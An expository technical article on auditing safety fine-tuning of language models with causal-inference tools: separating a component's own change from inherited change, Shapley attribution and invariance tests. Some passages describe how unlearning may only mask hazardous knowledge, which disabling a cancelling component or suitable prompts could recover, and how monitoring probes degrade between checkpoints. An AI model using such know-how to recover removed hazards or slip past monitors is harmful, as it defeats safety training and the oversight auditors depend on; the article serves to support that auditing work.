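# Inferring which internal mechanisms a safety fine-tuning run changed

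## Fine-tuning as an intervention with unknown targets

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it in shorter runs so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or loses some piece of knowledge. Fine-tuning changes the network's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine what it computes. The base model is the network before a fine-tuning run, the tuned model is the network after it, and a checkpoint is any saved state of the network.

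Developers choose the training data and the objective, and an automatic optimiser adjusts the model's weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms. After a safety fine-tuning run, a developer can report that the model refuses more often, but usually cannot say which internal mechanisms changed.

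Biologists face the same problem when they have measurements from before and after a drug changes a cell's behavior but don't know which genes the drug acts on. In causal inference, the drug is called an intervention and the genes it acts on directly are its targets, which must be inferred from the data. Fine-tuning is likewise an intervention on a network, and its unknown targets are the internal mechanisms it changes directly.

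### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector and carries that vector through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the running vector as a residual stream, a shared channel that does no processing itself but that every layer reads from and adds its result to.

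Each layer holds two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream, compares the query with the keys at other positions, and writes back a mix of the values, weighted by how well their keys matched. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, treats each position on its own. It multiplies the stream vector $h$ by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix, so that it adds $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$ to the stream. Each entry of the middle vector is a neuron. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer number $\ell$ computes

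$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads have written to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll this equation: the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written.

A component is any part with its own weights, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer, and its activation is the value it produces on a given input. *Weight Patching* (2026) takes heads and single neurons as the basic units because each adds a separate term to the stream. These units are convenient, but they may not correspond to separate functions in the network. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and heads respond to several unrelated things, and that some representations are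 spread over several layers.

### What the training runs optimise

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example conversations. Someone writes the response the developer wants, such as a refusal to explain how to build a bomb, and training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in that response.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People choose between pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. In symbols, for a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a model $\pi_\theta$, it maximises

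$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The last term penalises the model for drifting from a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the same objective for a closely related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker such as a mathematics answer key supplies $R$.

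Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ now stands for the logistic function. The tuned model should favour the preferred response over the rejected one by a wider margin than the reference copy does.

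Unlearning aims to remove knowledge or abilities from a model. A typical objective makes the model worse at predicting a "forget" set, such as texts on dangerous virology, while a second term maintains its performance on a "retain" set. Some methods instead scramble the activations that the forget texts produce at a chosen layer and train only a few layers, which narrows down where the changes could be. Apart from such restrictions, these objectives don't specify which component should change. They score the model's output, so training can make any internal change that improves the score.

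### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with one function per variable, which computes it from its direct causes, or parents. Causal theorists call that function the variable's mechanism. (Interpretability researchers often use the word more loosely, for whatever arrangement inside a network produces a behaviour.) Most such models include random noise. A trained network needs none: once the input is fixed, every activation follows. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the smallest useful case, with an input $X$ and three variables. The function written over each arrow computes the next variable from the one before it:

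$$X \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} H_1 \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} H_2 \xrightarrow{\;f_3\;} Y.$$

For example, let $X$ be a score from 0 to 10 for how dangerous a request looks. The base model computes $H_1 = X$ and $H_2 = \max(0, H_1 - 6)$, and its output $Y$ is a refusal whenever $H_2$ is above zero, so it refuses requests that score above 6. Now suppose a safety run changes the first function to $H_1 = 2X$ and leaves the functions for $H_2$ and $Y$ unchanged. The tuned model refuses requests that score above 3.

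| Score $X$ | Base $H_1$ | Base $H_2$ | Base output | Tuned $H_1$ | Tuned $H_2$ | Tuned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | comply | 4 | 0 | comply |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | comply | 10 | 4 | refuse |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | refuse | 16 | 10 | refuse |

The run replaced one function with another, but $H_1$ still takes $X$ as input and $H_2$ still takes $H_1$, so this is a soft intervention. A hard intervention would have replaced the function with a constant, cutting the variable off from its causes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) illustrate the difference with a logic circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Fixing one gate's output at 1 regardless of its inputs is a hard intervention. Changing the gate from an XNOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs agree, to an AND is a soft intervention, because the output still depends on the inputs.

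Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, use a change to a network's weights as their example of an operation that hard interventions cannot describe. They require a soft intervention's new function to take and return the same kinds of value as the old one and to depend on no new parents. Ordinary fine-tuning meets both conditions if the architecture defines the wiring, because training does not change which components can read from which. *Learning Unknown Intervention Targets in Structural Causal Models from Heterogeneous Data* (2023) instead reserves "soft intervention" for a change in a variable's noise that leaves its function intact, so its definition does not apply to a network without noise.

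A target is a variable whose function the intervention replaced. In the example, the only target is $H_1$. The values of $H_2$ also changed, but only because the inputs to $f_2$ changed, not the function itself.

A quantity is identifiable when the available data and the stated assumptions determine it, possibly up to some stated ambiguity. A different run could have kept $H_1 = X$ and replaced the second function with $H_2 = \max(0, H_1 - 3)$. That model also refuses exactly when the score exceeds 3. An observer who sees only refusals cannot tell the two runs apart on any input, so the target is not identifiable from refusals alone. Recorded values of $H_1$ would distinguish the runs, since they double in one case and are unchanged in the other.

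Statisticians usually face a harder version of this problem, in which the wiring is unknown too. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* (2016) gives an example of an experiment that reveals the causal structure only if the target is known. *SCOUT* (2026) lists several methods for estimating unknown targets, the earliest from 2015, and there are theorems on when such estimates can succeed. An investigator studying a neural network, by contrast, knows the wiring, can run both checkpoints on the same input, and can set any activation directly.

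However, one customary assumption is hard to justify for fine-tuning. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) states it as the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which a change in one mechanism neither influences another nor carries information about it. In fine-tuning, a single objective drives the changes to every component at once, so the change in one can compensate for the change in another.

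### Four meanings of "this part changed"

The plainest meaning of "changed" is that a component's weights differ, but different weights can compute the same function. Write the second function of the toy model as $v\max(0, wH_1 - b)$, with $w = 1$, $b = 6$ and $v = 1$. If training moved these to 2, 12 and one half, every weight would be different but the function would be the same. This is also true of whole transformers. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the residual stream, and all the matrices that interact with it, without altering the model's behaviour. No training run would rotate everything cleanly, but Barez and colleagues report that the directions in which a network represents some features can rotate during fine-tuning.

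A stricter meaning is that the component's function differs on relevant inputs. A variable is a target if its function changed in this sense. The restriction to relevant inputs matters because some changes can't affect any response. For example, if training had changed $f_2$ only for values of $H_1$ above 50, no request could expose the difference, because $H_1$ never exceeds 20, even after tuning. Auditors must also choose which inputs are relevant, so one who cares about ordinary chat and one who cares about adversarial prompts may list different targets for the same pair of models.

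Activations can also differ, and they are the easiest thing to measure, but a difference in a component's activation doesn't prove that the component itself changed. At a score of 5, $H_2$ goes from 0 to 4 although its function is the same. In a transformer, every component reads a sum of what earlier components wrote, so one early change can alter activations in all later layers. An investigator therefore has to separate changes in each component from changes in its input.

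Last, a component's contribution to behaviour may differ between the base and tuned models. Investigators usually test this with a hard intervention. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), for example, measures a unit's effect as the change in the model's loss when a constant replaces the unit's value. If $H_2$ is set to zero at a score of 5, the tuned model stops refusing, while the base model complies with or without the change. So $H_2$ now affects refusal at that score, although its own function is the same as before. The reverse happens at a score of 8, where $H_1$ doubles but the model still refuses, as it did before tuning. Something similar happens on a larger scale in real networks. Barez and colleagues cite work on pretraining in which the components that carry out an algorithm changed while the algorithm persisted.

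Training changed only one of $H_1$ and $H_2$, but at a score of 5, comparing activations flags both. Replacing each with zero and observing the effect on refusal also flags both.

### What subtracting the weights shows

The targets of fine-tuning can be unknown even to a developer who has the weights from before and after. Subtracting one set from the other doesn't single out the targets, because nearly all the components change.

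Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on publicly released checkpoints in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged, while preference and reinforcement learning methods left 68.5 to 96 per cent unchanged. For two DPO models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, the figures were 81.4 and 95.2 per cent. The changes were not concentrated in particular layers, but spread about equally thinly across nearly every matrix, except in layer normalisation. Almost every head in the model is therefore a target by the strict definition. For example, a head with 128 dimensions in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream has about two million weights in its four matrices, so if 81 per cent of them stayed fixed, close to 400,000 would still have changed.

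The count of unchanged weights is also less reliable than it looks. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 10 per cent and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues recounted with a tolerance that scales with the weight, on a different set of models trained for reasoning. They found that 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning and 36 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

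Rounding explains much of this. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99 per cent of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99 per cent look unchanged after that step in bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that most models run in. The format cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A full-precision copy accumulates these small changes, and some eventually become large enough to appear in bfloat16. The deployed model runs on the rounded numbers, so a weight that looks unchanged is unchanged for that model, but this is little evidence of where the training pressure fell.

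Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from one base model and used different data and algorithms. In the layer they report in detail, the sets of visibly changed weights overlapped by 55 to 60 per cent, against 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. They attribute the shared pattern to the geometry of the base model. If they are right, a map of the changed positions partly reflects the base model, and an auditor can learn correspondingly less from it about what the run taught the model. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the updates of two reinforcement learning models at the same layer are almost orthogonal, so runs can evidently change many of the same weights in unrelated directions.

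The size of a parameter change is also an unreliable guide to its effect. In the toy model, raising $v$ from 1 to 100 changes no answers, because any positive $H_2$ already produces a refusal. Lowering $b$ from 6 to 5.9 flips the answer for every request that scores between those two numbers.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) takes a more hopeful view of weight subtraction. It breaks each matrix of weight differences into directions ranked by strength, and argues that the top few encode the main capabilities that fine-tuning introduced. This is compatible with the finding of Mukherjee and colleagues that the updates are nearly full-rank, since a matrix can spread over every direction and still have a few dominant ones. The paper's monitoring method then checks how closely a model's activations line up with the top directions. It needs the activations because a weight difference acts only through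 the inputs that reach it. Subtraction alone can suggest directions to examine, but it cannot show which of them the model uses, or which component's new function altered the behaviour.

### Who needs the answer

The clearest case is an auditor who has to judge whether training removed a hazard or hid it. Suppose a developer runs unlearning on a model that could explain how to culture a dangerous virus, and the tuned model now fails every test question on the subject. The components that used to retrieve the knowledge may no longer do so, or they may work exactly as before while a later component cancels their output by writing its negative into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons in ordinary models already clear out what other layers have written, which makes the second possibility plausible. The model would fail the test questions either way,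 but in the second case anyone who disables the cancelling component, or finds a prompt that doesn't trigger it, may recover the knowledge. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the run changed the retrieving components or only something downstream of them.

People who monitor models often use probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations and flag signs of problems such as deception. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe fitted to one checkpoint degrades on another, and that an explanation of a model's internals validated at one checkpoint may fail at the next. If operators knew which components a fine-tuning run had altered, and which later components receive different inputs as a result, they would know which probes to refit before trusting them again.

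## Separating a component's own change from what it inherits

An investigator with both checkpoints can calculate how much of a component's activation change comes from its own altered function and how much from altered inputs. Let $f$ be the function that a component computes in the base model and $f'$ the function it computes in the tuned model. On a given prompt the component receives the input $h$ in the base model and $h'$ in the tuned model, so its activation goes from $f(h)$ to $f'(h')$. Now add and subtract $f'(h)$, the value that the tuned component would produce on the old input:

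$$f'(h') - f(h) = \underbrace{[f'(h) - f(h)]}_{\text{own change}} + \underbrace{[f'(h') - f'(h)]}_{\text{inherited change}}.$$

The own change is the difference in a component's output when its function changes but its input stays fixed. The inherited change is the further difference from then changing the input while keeping the new function. The equation holds for any function, including nonlinear ones. If training didn't change the function, the own change is zero, whatever happened upstream. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) defines the "fine-tuning effect" at an input $h$ as the own change of an MLP.

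### A worked example

Suppose a chain of two components computes $a = 2x$ and $b = 3a$. With the input $x = 1$, the base model gives $a = 2$ and $b = 6$. If training changes only the first function, to $a = x$, then $a$ falls by 1 and $b$ falls by 3. An investigator who ranked components by how far their activations moved would put $b$ first, even though training did not change the function that computes it.

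The split corrects this. Component $b$'s own change is $3 \cdot 2 - 3 \cdot 2 = 0$, and its inherited change is $3 \cdot 1 - 3 \cdot 2 = -3$. For $a$, the input $x$ is the same in both models, so its whole change of $-1$ is its own.

Now let training also change the second function, to $b = 4a$. The activation of $b$ goes from 6 to 4. It falls by 2, even though the new function multiplies its input by more than the old one did. Two functions and two inputs give four possible values of $b$:

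| | Old input, $a = 2$ | New input, $a = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Old function, $3a$ | 6 | 3 |
| New function, $4a$ | 8 | 4 |

The base model produces the 6 and the tuned model the 4. The equation above replaces the function first, which raises the output from 6 to 8 (an own change of $+2$), and then the input, which lowers it from 8 to 4 (an inherited change of $-4$). Replacing the input first instead lowers the output from 6 to 3 (an inherited change of $-3$), and replacing the function then raises it from 3 to 4 (an own change of $+1$). Both orders give a total change of $-2$, and there is no algebraic reason to prefer one.

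The two figures for the own change differ by

$$[f'(h') - f(h')] - [f'(h) - f(h)] = 1 - 2 = -1.$$

This gap is an interaction between the two changes, since neither produces it alone. Training raised the multiplier in $b$ by 1, which adds 2 to the output when $a$ is 2 but only 1 when $a$ is 1. The interaction can also be listed separately, as $+2$ for the function, $-3$ for the input and $-1$ for the interaction. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) measured interactions of this kind between earlier and later layers of real language models and found that they were positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models.

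The choice of route can determine whether an investigator finds a target at all. In the refusal model of the previous section, $H_1$ ranges from 0 to 10 in the base model and from 0 to 20 after training doubles it. Suppose the run had also altered the function for $H_2$, but only where $H_1$ exceeds 10. An investigator who used the old inputs would measure zero own change in $H_2$ on every request, and would detect the alteration only by using the new inputs.

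### Averaging over orders

Demographers and economists have worked with this split for decades. Two populations can have different death rates because one is older or because people of the same age die more often in one than in the other. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, trace the method to the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who published two-component and three-component versions in 1955. The two-component version weights each difference by the simple average of the two populations, while the three-component version reports the interaction separately. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published regression versions. In these, the analyst typically picks one group as the reference, which amounts to picking a route.

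The general form of Kitagawa's averaging is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Players join one at a time, each receives credit for the difference it makes on joining, and the Shapley value is a player's average credit over all possible orders. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, treat a deterministic function and its input as the two players. The function's credit is then

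$$\tfrac12\,[f'(h) - f(h)] + \tfrac12\,[f'(h') - f(h')].$$

In the example, the function of $b$ receives a credit of $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$ and the input receives $(-4 - 3)/2 = -3.5$. Each credit includes half of the interaction. Budhathoki and colleagues prove that the method's credits add up to the total change and that a function that did not change gets no credit.

Dividing the interaction equally is a convention, though, and it discards information. An average of 1.5 could come from own changes of $+2$ and $+1$, or from $+10$ and $-7$. In the second case, the change in function has opposite effects before and after the upstream change. In an extreme case from the 2022 paper, the function changes from $f(x) = x$ to $f'(x) = -x$ while the input changes from 1 to $-1$. Changing the function lowers the output by 2 at the old input and raises it by 2 at the new one, so the function's credit is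 zero. The input's credit is also zero, even though the function and the input both changed sign.

The same paper shows that the credits for successive changes don't sum to the credit for the overall change, which matters because developers often fine-tune in stages. Suppose supervised fine-tuning changes only $a$, to $a = x$, and preference training then changes only $b$, to $b = 4a$. The own change of $b$ is 0 in the first stage and $+1$ in the second, for a total of $+1$. An investigator who lacks the middle checkpoint and compares only the first and last models gets $+1.5$. If the stages had come in the other order, the total would have been $+2$.

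When both checkpoints are available, there is little reason to report only the average. Computing each of the two missing values, $f'(h)$ and $f(h')$, takes one extra evaluation, and reporting the component's own change at both $h$ and $h'$ shows the interaction.

### Attributing a change to many mechanisms

Averaging is more useful when many mechanisms may have changed and the question is how much each contributed to a change in one final outcome. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, developed a method for this. They start from a known causal graph and two samples of data, an old one and a new one. From each sample they estimate every variable's mechanism, which for them is the probability distribution of the variable given its parents. They then build hybrid systems that combine new mechanisms for some variables with old mechanisms for the rest.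 If $v(T)$ is the outcome when exactly the mechanisms in the set $T$ are new, mechanism $j$ out of $n$ receives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \not\ni j} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|T|}}\,\big[v(T \cup \{j\}) - v(T)\big].$$

The outcome can be any summary of the target variable, such as its mean. In the two-component chain, the four values of $v$ are the entries of the table, so the formula assigns $-3.5$ to $a$ and $+1.5$ to $b$. The change that $b$ inherits is now counted as part of $a$'s contribution. In a longer chain, the formula would divide the inherited change among all the upstream components.

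Their case study uses 30,718 records from a 1994 American census dataset to examine why men and women differ in how often they earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. The assumed graph has education influencing occupation, and both influencing income. The analysis attributed nearly all of the gap to the mechanism for occupation given education and almost none to income's own mechanism, so in the terms used here the income gap was almost entirely inherited. This result depends on how the dataset describes its variables. The paper notes that men and women tend to study different subjects. The dataset records that someone holds a bachelor's degree but not the subject, so any effect of that difference counts towards the occupation mechanism.

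The method also has to distinguish real changes from noise, because two samples from one unchanged system still yield slightly different estimates. Budhathoki and colleagues therefore first pool the samples, label each record as old or new, and test whether the label still helps to predict each variable once its parents are known. If it doesn't, they treat that variable's mechanism as unchanged and give it zero credit.

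A mechanism that gets zero credit may still have changed. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies the same kind of attribution to drops in a prediction model's accuracy, and its method gives zero credit both to mechanisms that did not shift and to those that shifted without affecting accuracy. A developer who used refusal rate as the outcome could likewise give zero credit to components that training had changed substantially.

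Neural networks are in some ways easier to analyze than a census. The wiring is known, a single activation has no sampling noise, and someone with both checkpoints can compute a hybrid of the old and new systems directly by running the old component on the new input. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* that ordinary data contain only the all-old and all-new systems. An analyst therefore has to estimate every hybrid, and can do so safely only where the two samples cover the same range of inputs. Someone who has only recorded activations faces the same problem.

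The greater obstacle is computation, because the number of hybrids doubles with each additional mechanism. A 32-layer model has more than four billion hybrids even if each layer counts as one mechanism. Investigators would have to approximate the result by sampling orders at random.

Researchers also disagree about whether to average over orders at all. In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), two of whom helped develop the 2021 method, now argue against averaging when the causes have a unique causal order. Their example is a shop whose revenue is units sold times average price. If price influences sales, they put the change in price first and regard the opposite order as impossible. In their simulations with independent ground truth, Shapley values ranked the causes correctly when the assumed graph was right, but the sizes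 of the contributions were inaccurate.

Their argument, applied to a transformer, would favour replacing earlier layers first, because information flows in one direction through the stack. In the example, that order gives $b$ an own change of $+1$. But for a single training run, the case for privileging one order is weak. The optimiser can adjust every layer at each step, so the order in which components compute is not an order in which training changed them. Anyone with the two checkpoints can also build the hybrid that their rule excludes, in which the new $b$ reads from the old $a$.

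### The split inside a language model

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) makes this split at every layer of a tuned language model. As the tuned model runs on a prompt, each layer's input from the residual stream is also given to the corresponding layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the "pre-training component". The tuned layer's output minus the base layer's is the "fine-tuning component", which is the layer's own change, measured on the input it receives in the tuned model. Adding both components to the stream reproduces the tuned model exactly.

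The name "pre-training component" can mislead, because it is not what the base model would compute on the prompt. In the two-component chain, the old function of $b$ gives 3 on the new input, whereas the base model gave 6. The missing 3 is inherited change. If $x_\ell$ and $x'_\ell$ are the residual streams entering layer $\ell$ in the base and tuned models, and $f_\ell$ and $f'_\ell$ are what the layer adds to the stream in each, then for models that share their token embeddings the final streams differ by

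$$x'_L - x_L = \sum_\ell [f'_\ell(x'_\ell) - f_\ell(x'_\ell)] + \sum_\ell [f_\ell(x'_\ell) - f_\ell(x_\ell)].$$

The left-hand sum contains the layers' own changes, and the right-hand sum contains the differences in output that unchanged layers would have produced because their inputs changed. A small change in an early layer itself can therefore have a large effect that appears mostly in the right-hand sum.

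Components' own changes affect behaviour. Nuti and colleagues multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 in open models of up to 13 billion weights. Raising the component by 25 per cent in Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. They also defined the tuning contribution as the size of the summed fine-tuning component at the last token divided by the combined sizes of the two summed components. Three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around safety training, lowered the tuning contribution.

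Nuti and colleagues' results also show that the score depends on the size of the unit. If the whole model counts as one layer, its input is the prompt, which is the same before and after training, so none of the difference is inherited. They compared this whole-model score with the layer-by-layer score on Llama 2 7B, using prompts that contained many examples of refusals followed by a harmless question. As they added examples, the whole-model score at first fell while the layer-by-layer score rose.

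### Weight changes that cancel

Training can also change two components in ways that offset each other. In the earlier example, $a = 2x$ and $b = 3a$. If training doubles the first multiplier and halves the second, then $a = 4x$ and $b = 1.5a$. At $x = 1$, $a$ doubles from 2 to 4 and $b$ stays at 6. The own change of $b$ is $-3$ if measured at the old value of $a$, and an inherited change of $+3$ cancels it. If the own change is measured at the new value of $a$, it is $-6$ and the inherited change is $+6$. An investigator who treats $a$ and $b$ as separate components finds that both changed, but one who treats the pair as a single component finds no change, because the pair computes $6x$ before and after training.

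Transformers contain many such pairs. An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) points out that multiplying the query matrix by any $c > 0$ and the key matrix by $1/c$ leaves every attention score, and hence every prediction, unchanged. A head's value and output matrices can be rescaled in the same way. So could the second function of the refusal model in the previous section, which has the form of an MLP neuron with the common ReLU nonlinearity, $\max(0, z)$. Such a rescaling changes the neuron's activation but not what it writes to the residual stream.

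The factor need not be a single number. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the general case, in which any invertible matrix $S$ can go between the paired attention matrices:

$$(W_Q S)(W_K S^{-\top})^\top = W_Q S S^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that for this design, under conditions such as full-rank matrices, insertions of this kind are the only weight changes that preserve the function, apart from reordering the heads. Many current models also encode word order by rotating their queries and keys (rotary position embedding). *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this restricts the matrices that can be inserted between queries and keys, but still permits the scalar factor and does not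 affect insertions between the value and output matrices.

A training run is unlikely to produce only an exact rescaling, but it may mix some rescaling with changes that matter, which distorts comparisons of single matrices. Gradient-based measures have the same weakness. *Same Function, Different Gradients* shows that rescaling a head makes its query and key gradients scale in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even when every head's function stays the same. An investigator can avoid the problem by comparing the products $W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_V W_O$, which rescaling does not alter, or by comparing what each head writes to the residual stream.

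Merging parts into larger units is safe here because nothing outside the head uses its queries or keys, so the difference cannot show up on any prompt. Merging is not always safe, however. If a third component in the chain above also used $a$, it would receive double its usual input, and the two weight changes would no longer cancel across the whole model.

The same is true of the unlearning example in the previous section. If an investigator treats the component that retrieves the knowledge and the later component that cancels its output as a single unit, the knowledge seems to disappear, but every layer between the two can still read it from the residual stream.

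## When unknown targets can be identified

Separating a component's own change from its inherited change requires running the tuned component on an input from the base model. A biologist who has only measurements from treated and untreated cells can't do anything comparable. Statisticians have proved several theorems about when such measurements are enough to identify the targets. They mostly had noisy systems such as cells in mind, so some of their assumptions fail in a neural network and others become unnecessary.

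### The invariance test

Suppose an intervention leaves a variable's function alone. The variable then responds to its direct causes exactly as it did before, even if those causes now take different values. In a noisy system the response is a probability distribution, so for every variable $X_j$ that is not a target,

$$p'(x_j \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}) = p(x_j \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(j)}).$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}(j)$ stands for the parents of $X_j$, and $p$ and $p'$ are the distributions before and after the intervention. An analyst tests a variable by comparing the two sides. If they differ, the variable is a target.

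*Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) describes how to do this with real data. If the relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, the analyst regresses $X_j$ on its parents in each data set and checks whether the coefficients and residual variance match. Otherwise, the analyst fits a more flexible regression and compares the residual distributions.

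In the refusal model of the first section, training changed $H_1 = X$ to $H_1 = 2X$ and left $H_2 = \max(0, H_1 - 6)$ alone, so $H_1$ fails the test. $H_2$ takes larger values after training, but it passes because conditioning on its parent, $H_1$, removes the inherited change. For example, when $H_1$ is 8, $H_2$ is 2 in both models. An analyst who conditioned on $X$ instead would wrongly flag $H_2$.

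The test therefore requires the correct parents. In a transformer, the auditor knows that a component's parents are the residual stream vectors it reads, because earlier components can affect it only through those vectors.

### When the wiring is unknown too

Statisticians usually have to infer the parents from the same data, and then not knowing the target can leave the causal structure ambiguous. *Causal Network Learning from Multiple Interventions of Unknown Manipulated Targets* gives the simplest case. Two variables are correlated, and either $X_1$ causes $X_2$ or the reverse. An experimenter performs a hard intervention on one of them, which cuts it off from its causes. If we know that the target was $X_1$ and the two variables still depend on each other, then $X_1$ must cause $X_2$. Without knowing the target, we could also explain the dependence by supposing that it was $X_2$ and that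 $X_2$ causes $X_1$.

This example uses only the dependence observed after the intervention. Measurements from before the intervention would usually show which variable was the target. If $X_1$ was the target and causes $X_2$, then the distribution of $X_1$ changes but the response of $X_2$ to $X_1$ does not. If $X_2$ was the target and causes $X_1$, then the distribution of $X_2$ changes but the response of $X_1$ to $X_2$ does not. Squires and colleagues prove more generally that, given baseline data and an assumption called faithfulness, the data identify every target and narrow down the causal graph as far as they would if the targets were already known.

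Their estimate counts a variable as a target only if its conditional distribution changes whatever set $S$ of other variables the analyst conditions on:

$$\hat I = \{\, i : p'(x_i \mid x_S) \neq p(x_i \mid x_S) \ \text{for every } S \,\}.$$

One of these sets is the true parent set, so a variable that is not a target passes at least once and never enters $\hat I$. A target might also pass for some $S$ by coincidence, and the analyst would then miss it. The faithfulness assumption rules out such coincidences.

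Squires and colleagues show what happens without it. Let $X_1$ have variance 1, and let $X_2$ equal $X_1$ plus independent noise of variance 1. The intervention halves the effect of $X_1$ on $X_2$ and raises the noise variance to 1.75. The variance of $X_2$ is $1 + 1 = 2$ before the intervention and $0.25 + 1.75 = 2$ after it, so its overall distribution is the same, and $X_2$ passes the test when $S$ is empty. A model in which $X_2$ causes $X_1$ and the intervention targeted $X_1$ reproduces both data sets exactly, so no amount of data can show which variable was the target.

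Knowing the causal graph resolves this case. If the arrow runs from $X_1$ to $X_2$, the only relevant comparison is of $X_2$ given $X_1$, where the coefficient has dropped from 1 to 0.5. In *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions*, Mascaro and Castelletti (2023) study known graphs under interventions that may also add or remove parents. They prove that under faithfulness the targets are still identifiable, though their new parents may not be. For instance, if an intervention targets two variables and adds an arrow between them, an auditor may be able to identify both targets from the data but not the arrow's direction. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no parents, so the auditor does not face this ambiguity.

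Knowing the wiring also makes the computation manageable. With 20 variables, each variable has $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, possible conditioning sets. UT-IGSP, the algorithm of Squires and colleagues, avoids trying them all by searching for an ordering of the variables that yields few arrows and few targets. It takes about 20 seconds on sparse graphs of 100 variables. A language model has far more heads and neurons than that, but an auditor who knows the parents of each head or neuron needs only one comparison for each.

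The usual defence of faithfulness is weaker for trained networks than for cells. Squires and colleagues point out that the exceptions have measure zero in linear Gaussian models, so randomly drawn parameters would almost never produce one. But an optimiser doesn't draw parameters at random. The drift penalty in RLHF and the retain term in unlearning both favour updates that leave most outputs unchanged, so training may select for changes whose effects nearly cancel.

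### The training run as a variable

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, treat finding the targets as an ordinary causal discovery problem. They pool all the data sets and add context variables that record which conditions each observation came from. An arrow from a context variable to $X_i$ means that the intervention targeted $X_i$. Analysts can apply many existing discovery methods to the pooled data, including some that allow for unmeasured common causes and feedback loops.

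For a fine-tuning run, the context variable $C$ is 0 for the base model and 1 for the tuned model. The targets are the components whose activations $C$ still helps predict once their inputs are known. Budhathoki and colleagues used this test to decide which mechanisms had changed between two samples.

Joint causal inference assumes that the system's variables do not cause the context. This holds for an auditor, because an activation on a test prompt can't influence which checkpoint the auditor loaded. Another assumption, about how context variables relate to one another, doesn't apply to a single training run because there is only one context variable. The approach also requires the assumptions of the chosen discovery method, which typically include faithfulness.

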